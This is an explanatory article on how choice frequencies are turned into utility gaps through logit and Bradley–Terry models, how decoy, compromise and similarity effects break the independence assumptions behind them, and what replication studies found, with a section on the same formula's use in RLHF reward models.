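# How the Options Shown Change Measured Preference Strength: Decoy, Compromise and Similarity Effects

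## How choices are turned into utility gaps

Preference strength is the degree to which someone favours one option over another. Two people may both prefer tea to coffee, one slightly and the other so strongly that she would rather go thirsty than drink coffee. Researchers can't measure this difference from a single choice, so they commonly infer it from how often each option is chosen when they offer the same options repeatedly or to many people. If tea is chosen 95 times in 100, they take the preference to be strong, and if it is chosen 55 times in 100, they take it to be weak. Economists use this method to forecast demand, and AI developers use the same arithmetic to train chatbots on people's judgments of the chatbots' answers.

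Calculating utility gaps from choices usually assumes that the comparison between two options comes out the same whatever else is on the menu, meaning all the options a chooser sees together in one question. Psychologists and marketing researchers have reported exceptions for decades. People may divide differently between two options when the menu also includes a worse version of one, a near-copy of one, or an extreme option that makes one of them the middle choice. A measured preference strength may therefore depend partly on the other options shown, and so on whoever selects them. How serious this is depends on the method used to turn choices into numbers.

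### Rankings and the sizes of gaps

A ranking shows which option is preferred but not by how much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) calls a numerical representation ordinal if it records order alone. Any numbers that give the better option the larger value will do, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 represent a ranking as well as scores of 1,000, 2 and 1. On a cardinal scale, the differences between numbers are also meaningful. In Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30, although the zero and the unit are conventions. Cardinal utility places options on such a scale, so the difference between two options' utilities, called the utility gap, measures how strongly the chooser prefers one to the other.

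Before the twentieth century, economists largely treated utility as a quantity of pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody had an accurate procedure for measuring it, and in the 1930s John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen wanted to remove cardinal utility from economics. Cardinal utility returned through work on gambles by Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and then John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. In its simplest form, their method gives the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. The researcher then looks for the probability at which a person is indifferent between a middle outcome for certain and a lottery that pays the best outcome with that probability and the worst outcome otherwise. If that probability is 0.8, the middle outcome has a utility of 0.8, and the gap between it and the worst outcome is four times the gap between it and the best.

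A ranking is enough when one person is choosing among certain outcomes, but a bargain between people also requires the sizes of the gaps between options. When one party ranks X above Y and the other ranks Y above X, the rankings alone can't determine who should give way or which concessions would be a fair exchange. John Nash's bargaining solution, the best-known formal answer, selects the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' utility gains over having no agreement. According to a textbook passage quoted in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *thirteen ways to split a cake*, such a solution uses cardinal information without comparing one person's utility with another's. Doubling all of one party's utilities doesn't affect the settlement, but enlarging one of her gaps while leaving the others alone can change it, which is why an inflated gap matters in a negotiation.

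### Luce's rule and the logit model

Gambles make for slow measurement, and most records of choice contain none. The alternative is to work from how often each option wins.

In 1959 the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce published a rule for this. Each option has a positive strength, and the probability of choosing it is its strength divided by the total strength of everything on the menu. Options with strengths 7 and 3 win 70 and 30 per cent of the time. Luce derived the rule from what he called the choice axiom, which Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2020), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, write as

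$$p(a,A) = p(a,B)\,p(B,A).$$

Here $A$ is a menu, $B$ is a smaller menu inside it that contains the option $a$, and $p(B,A)$ is the probability that a choice from $A$ lands somewhere in $B$. In a restaurant, the chance that a diner orders the salmon from the full card equals the chance that she orders some fish from the full card, multiplied by the chance that she would pick the salmon from a card listing only the fish. Provided every option has some chance of beating every other in a straight contest, the axiom holds exactly when each option has a number $u(a)$ such that

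$$p(a,A) = \frac{e^{u(a)}}{\sum_{c \in A} e^{u(c)}}.$$

This is the logit model. It is Luce's rule with strength written as the exponential of utility.

The same formula also follows from a story about noise. Suppose a chooser always takes the option with the highest utility, but utility on any one occasion is a fixed part plus a random part, $U_a = u(a) + \varepsilon_a$. The random part covers mood, attention and whatever else the researcher cannot see. If the random parts are independent and follow the standard type I extreme value distribution (also known as the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve), then the choice probabilities are exactly those of the logit model, as Rodríguez, in *The Conditional Logit Model*, sets out. *Logit* (2009), a chapter of *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, credits this step to A. A. J. Marley and its converse to the economist Daniel McFadden: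 if the logit formula holds, the noise must have that distribution. With only two options on the menu the formula shrinks to the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians had published in 1952:

$$p(a,\{a,b\}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u(a)-u(b))}}.$$

Getting from shares to a utility gap now takes one line. Divide the probability of $a$ by the probability of $b$. The denominators are the same, so they cancel, and the natural logarithm removes the exponential:

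$$\ln\frac{p(a,A)}{p(b,A)} = \ln\frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(b)}} = u(a)-u(b).$$

The utility gap between two options is the log-odds of choosing one over the other. Suppose a shop sells two bicycles, and 70 per cent of buyers choose the more expensive, better-made one. The odds are 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, and the utility gap is the logarithm of 2.33, about 0.85. An even split gives a gap of 0, a 90 to 10 split gives 2.20, and a 99 to 1 split gives 4.60. A ten-point rise in share adds about 0.41 to the gap when it starts from 50 per cent, but about 2.5 when it starts from 89 per cent. If everyone picks the same bicycle, the log-odds are infinite, and the method cannot measure how strong the preference is.

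The gap of 0.85 is measured relative to the noise in buyers' choices. Rodríguez notes that the variance of this noise cannot be separated from the other quantities in the model, so the analyst has to fix it by convention. Under the usual convention, the noise in each option's utility has a standard deviation of about 1.28, which follows from the variance formula in TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model*, and a gap of 0.85 is about two thirds of that. If the buyers took more care and the noise halved, while the bicycles were worth exactly as much to them as before, the log-odds would double to 1.69 and the more expensive bicycle's share would rise to 84 per cent. Someone who looked only at the shares would wrongly conclude that the buyers' preference had grown stronger. Comparing gaps across people or occasions therefore requires some reason to think the noise was equally large in each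 case.

Choice counts pooled from many people are also ambiguous. A 70 to 30 split might mean either that each buyer wavers and picks the more expensive bicycle seven times in ten, or that seven buyers in ten would always pick it and the other three never would. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, interpret the logit model in the second way, with the noise representing differences in taste between randomly drawn individuals. On that interpretation, the utility gap of 0.85 describes how a population divides and may not describe any one person's strength of preference.

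The gaps have cardinal content because they can be added to make testable predictions that a ranking could not. If people choose the more expensive bicycle over the cheaper one by 70 to 30, and the cheaper one over a scooter by 70 to 30, they should choose the more expensive bicycle over the scooter by a gap of 1.69, or about 84 to 16. But the mathematics does not require a gap computed from choice frequencies to agree with one computed from lotteries. The two come from different measurement procedures, so their agreement would be an empirical finding.

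### What the model assumes about the rest of the menu

The cancelling of denominators is where the rest of the menu drops out. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is the general name for what happened there. It requires that for any two options $a$ and $b$, and any two menus $A$ and $B$ that both contain them,

$$\frac{p(a,A)}{p(b,A)} = \frac{p(a,B)}{p(b,B)}.$$

The logit model implies this equality because both sides equal $e^{u(a)-u(b)}$, which does not depend on the menu. Conversely, assuming IIA and ruling out zero probabilities implies the logit formula, since Luce's choice axiom is equivalent to these odds being constant across menus, as Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues recount.

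Regularity is a weaker requirement. Adding an option to a menu must never raise the choice probability of an option already there. Formally, if $B$ is a part of $A$ and $a$ is in $B$, then

$$p(a,A) \le p(a,B).$$

The logit model implies this too. Enlarging the menu does not change the numerator $e^{u(a)}$ but adds positive terms to the denominator, so the fraction can only fall. Suppose the shop adds a third bicycle as attractive as the cheaper one. The strengths are now 7, 3 and 3, and the shares become 54, 23 and 23 per cent. Both original bicycles have lost buyers, but the ratio between their shares is still 7 to 3.

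IIA implies regularity, because an added option that leaves the ratios between the old shares unchanged must shrink all of those shares by the same factor. Regularity does not imply IIA. It holds in every model in which choosers maximise a utility with a random part, whatever the distribution of the noise and even if the noise is correlated across options, because an option chosen from the larger menu must beat all its old rivals as well as the new ones. So a failure of IIA may only mean that the analyst assumed the wrong noise distribution, but no noise distribution can explain a failure of regularity. In that case, the added option changed what the old options were worth to the chooser or how the choice was made.

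The choice axiom implies that a decoy nobody picks should have no effect on the choice between the other two options. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues extend Luce's theorem to menus in which some options are never chosen. If nobody picks the third option, the probability of choosing one of the first two is 1, and the axiom then gives each of them exactly the share it had when only those two were offered.

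Two other well-known conditions are also called IIA. In Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, the condition requires that society's ranking of two alternatives depend only on how individuals rank those two, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains. People's preferences vary there, while the set of alternatives stays fixed. In Nash's theory of bargaining, the condition requires that the agreed outcome remain the solution when other possible agreements are removed. Neither condition involves probabilities. Luce regarded his axiom as a probabilistic version of Arrow's principle, while Ray, in 1973, placed it in "a different category altogether". Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues proved a formal link between Luce's axiom and a separate condition of Arrow's, which concerns choices from different menus rather than voting. Only the constant ratio of choice probabilities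 matters for measuring utility gaps.

### Three places to put a third option

A context effect is any change in the relative choice of two options caused by the other options on the menu. Researchers usually define the main ones on a plane with one attribute on each axis, such as price and quality. Of the two bicycles, the more expensive one costs \$900 and scores 80 out of 100 for quality, and the cheaper one costs \$500 and scores 60. Neither is better on both attributes, so a buyer has to trade price against quality. The effects differ in where the third bicycle falls on the plane.

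Suppose the third bicycle costs \$950 and scores 75. It is worse than the \$900 bicycle on both price and quality, but it is better made than the \$500 bicycle, though it costs more. The third bicycle is then a decoy, the \$900 bicycle is its target and the \$500 bicycle is the competitor. A decoy effect, which many writers call the attraction effect, occurs if the target's share goes up. The designer of the menu can reverse the roles by making the third bicycle a \$550 model that scores 55, which is a decoy for the \$500 bicycle.

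Suppose instead that the third bicycle costs \$1,400 and scores 95. Neither of the other bicycles dominates it, so a buyer with enough money might well want it. The \$900 bicycle is now the middle option instead of the most expensive one. A compromise effect occurs if buyers then choose the \$900 bicycle more often relative to the \$500 one.

Suppose instead that the new bicycle costs \$910 and scores 81. It is nearly identical to the \$900 bicycle, with a slightly higher price and a slightly better score. The similarity effect occurs if the new bicycle takes its buyers mainly from the one it resembles. In the extreme case, the new bicycle is a clone, meaning an exact or near duplicate.

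The shares below are invented, to show what each effect would do to the measured gap.

| Third bicycle | Share of \$900 bicycle | Share of \$500 bicycle | Share of third | Log-odds, \$900 to \$500 | Assumption broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 | – | 0.85 | – |
| One that obeys the logit model | 56 | 24 | 20 | 0.85 | None |
| \$950, quality 75 (decoy) | 76 | 22 | 2 | 1.24 | Regularity and IIA |
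| \$1,400, quality 95 (extreme) | 60 | 20 | 20 | 1.10 | IIA |
| \$910, quality 81 (similar) | 37 | 28 | 35 | 0.28 | IIA |

The decoy row is the hardest to reconcile with any stable utility. Adding a bicycle that almost nobody wants raises the \$900 bicycle's share from 70 to 76 per cent, which violates regularity and therefore IIA. In the compromise row, the middle bicycle loses buyers overall and gains only relative to the cheaper one, so regularity holds. A stronger compromise effect could violate regularity too, if it raised the middle option's share above 70 per cent. The similarity effect violates only IIA, and a fairly ordinary model can accommodate it. A buyer in the mood for a good bicycle will value both of the good ones highly that day, so the random parts of their utilities rise and fall together, but the logit model wrongly assumes that they are independent. Rodríguez describes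 a probit model, with normally distributed noise, that allows this correlation.

These effects can also work against each other. On the plane, the \$1,400 bicycle is closer to the \$900 one than to the \$500 one. If only resemblance mattered, it would take most of its buyers from the \$900 bicycle and narrow the gap, whereas a compromise effect widens it. Both effects could occur among the same buyers and roughly cancel, so an unchanged ratio is weaker evidence for IIA than it looks. A decoy also has to be close to its target, so a small change in price or quality can make it compete with the target instead of making the target look better.

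A researcher who has data from only one of these menus will still get a utility gap from the formula, and it will look equally precise whichever menu was used.

### The same formula in AI training

Developers of chatbots use this formula in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for steering a language model towards responses that people like. In the standard version people see a prompt with two candidate responses and pick the better one. The developers then train a reward model, a second model that gives each response a numerical score $r$. For every recorded choice the training penalty is

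$$-\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}},$$

which is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability of the choice that the person actually made. If 70 per cent of people prefer one response to another, the average penalty is lowest when the two scores differ by 0.85. The reward is a logit utility under another name.

Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, reports that almost everyone trains on pairwise choices with this penalty. Annotators often supply more than a choice. Anthropic had people grade early comparisons for its Claude models on an eight-point scale that recorded how much better one response was. But developers generally reduce such grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so the strength of preference in the finished reward model comes from how often responses of one kind beat responses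 of another, not from the grades people gave.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) surveys many newer methods, but they have changed this step less than their number might suggest. Direct preference optimisation, one of the best known, drops the separate reward model but keeps the Bradley–Terry formula. When people rank several responses, the Plackett–Luce model applies Luce's rule first to the whole list and then to whatever remains after each pick. Some methods don't use the Bradley–Terry formula. Identity preference optimisation uses a squared penalty, and Kahneman–Tversky optimisation needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each response.

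In RLHF, the size of a utility gap affects how strongly the trained model favors the better response. RLHF typically balances reward against a penalty for drifting away from the original language model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of that penalty. In the solution Raheja and Pochhi give, the ideal trained model produces a response with a probability proportional to its original probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. With $\beta$ at 1, a gap of 0.85 between two responses multiplies the odds of the better one by 2.33. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the same gap multiplies them by roughly 4,800. A smaller $\beta$ magnifies errors in the measured gap in the same way.

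Xu and colleagues state that current RLHF algorithms rely on models that assume IIA, and that human preferences between texts violate this assumption. They add that the flaw is not pronounced in the most common approach, which trains a reward model on pairs. That makes sense, because a person who sees only two responses can't be swayed by a third. However, the scores must still add up across pairs, and Lambert doubts that human preferences are consistent enough for that. The risk grows when people see more than two responses at once. Lambert describes picking one from many as the default way to collect preferences about generated images, and in that setup each image is part of the context in which people judge the others.

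## A dominated third option: the 1982 decoy experiments and attempts to repeat them

By the 1970s psychologists knew that IIA could fail, because a new product tends to take buyers from the products it resembles. Regularity looked safer, and R. Duncan Luce wrote in 1977 that it was the only general property of choice probabilities that experiments had not refuted. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, thought regularity had survived because of the menus researchers used. Luce had restricted his model to undominated options, and many researchers who tested it also left dominated options out.

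Dominated options are hard to place on a utility scale, even in theory. Huber and colleagues use beer as an example. One beer costs \$1.80 a six-pack and has a quality rating of 50 out of 100, and another costs \$2.60 and rates 70. A third costs \$1.80 and rates 40. Nobody should pick the third beer over the first, so the gap between them on the scale, measured in log-odds, is infinite. Some people will pick the third beer over the second because it is cheaper, and people will divide between the first and the second, so both of those gaps are finite. But the gap between the first beer and the third has to equal the sum of the other two, and two finite numbers can't add up to an infinite one. In practice people make mistakes, which keeps all the gaps finite, but dominated options are still hard to fit on the scale.

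### The 1982 experiment

Huber and colleagues asked 153 business students to choose between options within each of six product classes, which were cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, photographic film and television sets. Two numbers on paper described each option, such as ride quality and miles per gallon for a car, or driving time and stars for a restaurant. Each class had a target, a competitor and a decoy, and the researchers tried four positions for the decoy. The table gives the beer example for each position, with the average gain in the target's share across the product classes.

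| Option | Price | Quality | Average gain for target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | \$1.80 | 50 | – |
| Competitor | \$2.60 | 70 | – |
| Decoy with lower quality | \$1.80 | 40 | 13 points |
| Decoy with much lower quality | \$1.80 | 30 | 13 points |
| Decoy with higher price | \$2.20 | 50 | 4 points |
| Decoy worse on both | \$2.20 | 40 | 8 points |

Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys, so the researchers could compare each student's choices with and without them. The effect was weak. Across 552 pairs of answers, students chose the target 53 per cent of the time without a decoy and 56 per cent with one, and they chose the decoy 2 per cent of the time. The log-odds of choosing the target over the competitor were 0.10 without the decoy and 0.30 with it. Students switched between target and competitor 109 times, and in 69 of those cases they had picked the target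 when the decoy was present. When Huber and colleagues counted each choice of the decoy as a loss for the target, the result was only marginally significant.

Comparing groups of students showed a larger effect. The target's share was higher with a decoy than without one in 18 of 24 cases, and the average gain was 9 points. By product, the gain ranged from 2 points for lotteries to 16 for television sets.

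Huber and colleagues attributed the difference to memory, since students who remembered their first answers could repeat them. A student who chose the target because of the decoy would then choose it again two weeks later, and her two answers would show no effect. Memory is less of a problem for the group comparison, but may still affect it. The no-decoy figures come from about 102 people for each product, while the decoy groups for cars include 147 of the 153 students. Many of the 102 may therefore have been students taking the retest, though the paper doesn't report this. If so, some had earlier seen decoys for one option and some for the other, and any remaining effects would have partly cancelled out in the average.

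In one result from the group comparison, 44 per cent of 102 people chose car A over car B when there was no decoy. When the menu included a decoy for car A, 66 per cent of 38 people chose car A. The log-odds rise by about 0.9, from −0.24 to 0.66, so the estimated utility gap changes from a slight preference for car B to a clear preference for car A.

The conversion needs some care because log-odds compare the target with the competitor, and people who chose the decoy might otherwise have chosen either. If the 66 per cent is a share of everyone, and 2 per cent chose the decoy, as in the retest data, then 32 per cent chose car B and the shift is 0.97. This adjustment matters much less here than the size of the group. Sixty-six per cent of 38 people is 25 people, and if the two groups count as independent samples, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the shift is roughly 0.1 to 1.7, so its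 direction is reasonably secure but its size is uncertain.

### Why a useless option might help

Two of Huber and colleagues' explanations concern how people read the numbers. The first is that adding a beer with a quality rating of 40 widens the range of quality on the menu from 20 points to 30, which may make the competitor's 20-point lead look smaller. The results don't fit this explanation well, because a beer rated 30 widens the range further but did not help the target more. The second is that a beer at \$2.20 adds a third price between \$1.80 and \$2.60, which might draw attention to price or make the target's 80-cent advantage feel larger. Decoys of this kind produced the smallest gain, 4 points, which was not statistically significant.

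People may also compare options two at a time. If someone compares the decoy with the competitor first and prefers the decoy, the competitor is eliminated without being compared with the target. Or they may count how many comparisons each option wins, which favors the target because it easily beats the decoy. People may also want to save effort. Only the comparison between the target and the decoy has an obvious answer, so they may make that one, choose the target and stop. Huber and colleagues also considered a mistaken inference about popularity, in which a student who assumes that everything on the menu sells well takes the decoy as a sign that other people like that sort of product.

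Later writers also proposed that the target is easier to justify, because the chooser can give as her reason that it beats another option outright. Kivetz, Netzer and Srinivasan argued in 2004 that decoys are powerful because they supply a compelling justification for buying one option over another. In 1989, seven years after the first experiment, Simonson wrote in *Choice Based on Reasons* that there were still "considerable doubts" about the underlying cause.

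The 0.9 means something different under each explanation. If the decoy changes how much 20 points of quality seem to be worth, the chooser's preference between the two original beers has changed, at least while she is looking at the menu. If she merely stopped after the easiest comparison, the beers may be worth exactly what they were before, and the log-odds reflect a shortcut. On the popularity account, she takes the decoy as information. Choice shares alone can't show which explanation is right, and the formal models of the process differ in which value stays fixed.

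### Tasted, pictured and described goods

For thirty years, most researchers kept the original experiment's format, in which each option was a pair of numbers. Shoppers rarely see products that way. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, pointed out that people buying a television look at screens in the shop rather than choose between one rated 7.3 at \$390 and one rated 8.8 at \$610. They ran 19 studies in which people could taste, see or otherwise judge at least one attribute without a number. The samples ranged from 68 to 681 people and included students in the United States and Asia, as well as picnickers at a Fourth of July celebration.

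The decoys were obviously inferior to the options they resembled. People tasted cherry, grape and half-strength grape Kool-Aid. They chose among an apple, an orange and a mouldy orange, or among the films *Speed*, *Grease* and *Grease 2*. The decoy for a brown jellybean that tasted of chocolate was another brown jellybean that tasted of dirt. None of the 19 studies produced a significant decoy effect, and the only significant change was in the opposite direction. Volvic's share against another bottled water fell from 70 to 52 per cent when the menu also included a decoy called Duck Fart Spring Water.

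Frederick and colleagues looked for a rise in the target's share of all choices, which would violate regularity. This is a demanding test, because the utility gap between target and competitor can change without meeting it. In the hotel study, the target room's share fell from 70 to 67 per cent. But the decoy room took 13 per cent and the competitor's share fell from 30 to 20 per cent, so the log-odds of target over competitor rose by about 0.36. With only 129 people, that rise could easily be chance. Converting the published percentages for all 19 results to log-odds shows movement towards the target in at most seven and away from it in the other twelve, so the choice of measure does not explain the missing effect.

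These 19 studies differ from the older ones in many ways besides lacking numbers, so Frederick and colleagues ran further experiments in which they kept the options the same and changed how they presented them.

In the first of these, 507 people chose between a 73 per cent chance of \$197 and a 28 per cent chance of \$516. The decoy was a 23 per cent chance of \$507. Some people saw the probabilities as numbers and others as the shaded part of a wheel with a spinning pointer. A second experiment repeated this with smaller prizes. For televisions, the target cost \$350 and the competitor \$503. The decoy had a much worse picture than the target but cost \$339, so the target only nearly dominated it. The researchers used graphics software to make a good, a middling and a poor image, and a separate group of 80 people rated each one out of 10. People choosing a television saw picture quality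 as either the images or their average ratings. The shares below are from Frederick and colleagues, and the log-odds are calculated from their counts.

| Choice | Format | Target, no decoy | Target, with decoy | Decoy's share | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gambles | Numbers | 14% | 28% | 2% | +0.87 |
| Large gambles | Wheels | 24% | 26% | 0% | +0.12 |
| Small gambles | Numbers | 21% | 37% | under 1% | +0.77 |
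| Small gambles | Wheels | 34% | 35% | under 1% | +0.03 |
| Televisions | Ratings | 33% | 57% | 2% | +1.00 |
| Televisions | Photographs | 53% | 35% | 2% | −0.73 |
| Televisions, web survey | Ratings | 29% | 28% | 16% | +0.20 |
| Televisions, web survey | Photographs | 24% | 17% | 13% | −0.25 |

The shifts in the first six rows are about as large with numbers as the shift for car A. They almost disappear with wheels and reverse with photographs, although the fall from 53 to 35 per cent was only marginally significant (p = 0.07).

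With the decoy on the menu, the risky gamble had nearly the same share in both formats, 28 per cent against 26 in the first experiment and 37 against 35 in the second. The formats differed when only two options were offered. There, replacing the numbers with a wheel raised the risky gamble's share by about as much as adding the decoy did in the numerical format. Misreading the wheels doesn't explain this, because people in a follow-up estimated the chances accurately, at 71 and 28 per cent on average. It is hard to tell from these data whether the wheel prevented a decoy effect or had already produced the increase that the decoy would have caused.

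The last two rows come from a survey that interrupted more than 4,000 people on their way to another web page. Between 13 and 16 per cent of them chose the decoy, which suggests that many people clicked at random. Frederick and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that everyone who chose the decoy was guessing, and that equally many guessers chose each of the other options. After the correction, the shift with ratings is 1.02 instead of 0.20, and the shift with photographs is −0.10. With ratings, the estimated change in the utility gap is therefore either small or very large, depending on this assumption about inattentive respondents. This is barely a problem when only 2 per cent choose the decoy.

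Asking people to produce their own numbers had mixed results. Frederick and colleagues found no decoy effect in a group that estimated the odds on the wheels before choosing. When people rated the television pictures before choosing, the decoy had a small effect, raising the target's share from 34 to 41 per cent.

### Failed repetitions and the reply

Frederick and colleagues also tried to repeat published decoy effects that had not relied on pairs of numbers, and failed. One concerned a subscription offer that Dan Ariely made famous in his book *Predictably Irrational*. Buyers could have web access alone, or print and web together for \$125, and the decoy was print alone, also for \$125. In the earlier study by Kivetz and colleagues, with 59 MBA students, the decoy raised the share choosing the combined subscription from 43 to 72 per cent, and Ariely reported that it rose from 32 to 84.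 When Frederick and colleagues offered picnickers the same choice, the share fell from 26 to 23 per cent. Nine per cent took print alone, so some people either missed the free web access or didn't want it.

Frederick and colleagues had more success with orange juice, but the result depended on how quality was presented. A \$2.00 can had a quality rating of 70, a \$1.20 can had 50, and the decoy was a \$1.10 can with 30. With ratings alone, the decoy raised the share of the \$1.20 can from 26 to 56 per cent. When a verbal description accompanied each rating (the decoy had a "slight flavor of fermented oranges"), the share rose from 14 to 26 per cent. In a further study with 517 people, they removed the ratings and kept the descriptions, and the share fell from 26 to 22 per cent, even though the descriptions made clear which juice was worst.

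Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, reached a similar view from a larger set of attempts. They tried to produce the effect 91 times across 23 product classes and got 11 reliable results, significantly fewer than expected given the statistical power of their studies. When pictures or meaningful verbal descriptions distinguished the options, they found decoy effects no more often than chance would produce.

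Huber, Payne and Puto replied the same year. According to the summary in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025), they listed conditions that can suppress the effect. People may already have a strong preference between target and competitor, fail to notice that the target dominates the decoy, differ widely in how they weigh the attributes, or strongly like or dislike the decoy itself. On this view, adding a mouldy orange does not draw people to a fresh one if they already want an apple.

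The reply is a fair objection to some of the 19 studies. One decoy was a shop-brand orange juice that cost 20 cents less than the Tropicana it was supposed to promote, and 13 per cent of people chose it, so for them it was a reasonable purchase rather than a decoy. But an effect that needs a nearly undecided buyer, an obvious dominance relation and an inoffensive decoy is narrower than the one in the marketing textbooks. Trendl, Stewart and Mullett tested this defence in 2021 with choices among real films. According to *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, their study met all the conditions on the list, and the effect was zero.

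### Pictures of quantities and pictures of qualities

Researchers have reported the effect in honeybees, hummingbirds and slime moulds, so it doesn't seem to require numbers. Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, suggested that it depends on whether people can perceive an attribute as an amount. For example, people can see one bottle as twice as big as another, but they can't see the difference between a red bottle and a green one as a difference in amount.

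The experimenters showed nearly 1,500 people a photograph of olive oil bottles, with no numbers displayed. One bottle was big and one was small, both were full, and people knew that a bigger bottle cost more. The decoy was a third bottle of the same size and price as one of the others, but with less oil in it. Without a decoy, 42.5 per cent chose the big bottle. With a part-filled big bottle added, 69.9 per cent did, and with a part-filled small bottle, 19.9 per cent did. These figures leave out the 24 people who chose a decoy, too few to affect the pattern. The log-odds of choosing the big bottle over the small one are −0.30 without a decoy, 0.84 with the big decoy and −1.39 with the small one. The experimenters therefore moved the utility gap by more than 2.2 and reversed its sign by changing which size of bottle was part-filled.

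Brendl and colleagues found the reverse with attributes that are not amounts. In one experiment, people imagined choosing a logo for a company called United. The target and the competitor differed in typeface, and the decoy had the target's typeface with clumsy letter spacing. Adding the decoy cut the target's share from 55 to 46 per cent. In another experiment, people chose a sign with an arrow on it, and adding a sign with a distorted arrow in the target's colours cut the target's share from 40.3 to 31.5 per cent. These are shifts of −0.36 and −0.38 in log-odds.

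A similarity effect, in which the added option takes support from the target, can't explain the fall in the target's share. Only 1.5 per cent of the people who saw the bad logo chose it, and only two people in the whole experiment chose the bad sign. The lost support went to the competitor, whose share rose from 45 to 54 per cent with the logos. This also violates regularity, but in 1982 it was the target that gained. Researchers call this a repulsion effect. Brendl and colleagues suggest that people group the two similar options together and think less of the target because of the decoy's flaws. A third experiment, with scarf fabrics, found an effect in the same direction, but it is harder to interpret because the researchers had to exclude 577 of about 1,500 people for preferring the intended decoy to its target.

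The distinction between amounts and qualities fits many of the results, but not all. The shaded part of a wheel is an amount, yet Frederick and colleagues found no decoy effect with wheels. Brendl and colleagues found an effect when they drew gambles as pool tables with winning areas of different sizes, and another with photographic prints that varied in size and sharpness, although Frederick's television pictures also differed partly in sharpness. Brendl and colleagues themselves say that visible amounts are neither necessary nor sufficient for the effect. Results with graphs are also mixed. Aviz's *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (2016) reports three online experiments with scatterplots, of which two gave good evidence of a decoy effect and one was inconclusive.

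### Tests from 2025

Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the most systematic test so far in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*. In a registered report, a journal accepts the plan before the researchers collect the data, so a null result still gets published. They recruited 2,293 people online and offered them paper towels, highlighters, walking shoes, apartments, laptops and cars. They varied whether people saw numbers or bar graphs, how the table was laid out and which of six orders the options appeared in. The decoy effect was significant in 23 of the 24 combinations.

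On average, people chose the target about 1.5 times as often as the competitor (a log-odds of 0.41). Each option in a pair was the target in half of the menus, so moving the decoy from one option to the other changed the log-odds by about 0.8. The effect was weaker with bar graphs than with numbers. It was strongest when the options were ordered decoy, target, competitor, and weakest when the competitor was in the middle, perhaps because people compare neighbouring options. The layout made no difference, contrary to an earlier finding by Cataldo and Cohen.

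Two features of the study limit how widely its result applies. Paper towels and highlighters had produced very strong effects in an earlier experiment, and Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that choosing them may have biased the outcome. The effect was significant in 20 of 24 combinations for those two products, and in 11 for the apartments, laptops and cars. Also, every option was described by a pair of amounts, shown as numbers or as bars. The study is therefore strong evidence against the idea that decoy effects are a fluke of small samples, but it provides little evidence about decoy effects for Kool-Aid or films.

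The main test also compares menus with opposite decoys, rather than a three-option menu with a two-option one. This comparison can show that IIA fails, but not that any option's share rose above its share in a two-option menu. Castillo makes the related point that researchers have used "attraction effect" for two different effects, only one of which violates regularity.

Other experiments ask people to pick the largest of several shapes instead of the one they prefer. Jennifer Trueblood and colleagues reported a small decoy effect with rectangles in 2013, but later researchers found that it reversed when the rectangles were arranged in a triangle instead of a row. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, from December 2025, attributes much of this to the decoys. Suppose the target is 10 wide and 5 high and the competitor is 5 wide and 10 high. A decoy 10 wide and 4 high is as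 wide as the target but not as high, and it is wider than the competitor, so only the target dominates it when width and height are compared separately. But for people who judge by area, the decoy is worse than both, because its area is 40 and theirs are 50. The decoy effect appeared even in a triangle with star shapes that made the target's advantage over the decoy easier to see than the competitor's. Rectangles in a triangle produced neither a decoy effect nor a reversal on average.

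*Perceptual Decoys Do Not Reliably Bias Choice*, a preprint, reports an experiment that gave 50 people a task in which rhesus macaques had shown a decoy effect. Each person completed 400 trials. The decoy did not reliably affect their choices, although the researchers had predicted that it would.

These results settle most of the original dispute. Decoy effects are repeatable when people compare amounts and can easily see that one option beats another. They are weak or absent for most of the tasted, pictured and described goods tested, and some pictures produce the opposite effect. It is still unclear why particular cases, most obviously the wheels, turn out as they do.

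### Measuring from tables, prose and images

A table of numbers is the most convenient format for measuring preferences because the researcher can set each attribute exactly, but it is also the format in which dominated options distort the results most. In the clearest numerical experiments above, they moved the gap by between 0.8 and 1.0, enough to double or eliminate the 0.85 gap between the two bicycles. Researchers can avoid the problem by leaving dominated options off the menu, or sometimes by showing a decoy for each side equally often. In the olive oil experiment, the two decoy menus average −0.28, very close to the −0.30 from the plain pair, because the two decoys happened to be about equally strong. A researcher has to measure the plain pair to know whether they are.

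Descriptions and pictures are less likely to produce the classic decoy effect, but they can still shift preferences. A badly spaced logo lowered the measured preference for a good one by more than a third of a log-odds unit, and a researcher who expected either a normal decoy effect or none would have missed it. If a poor version of an option puts some people off that option and reassures others, the overall share may stay the same even though individual preferences have changed.

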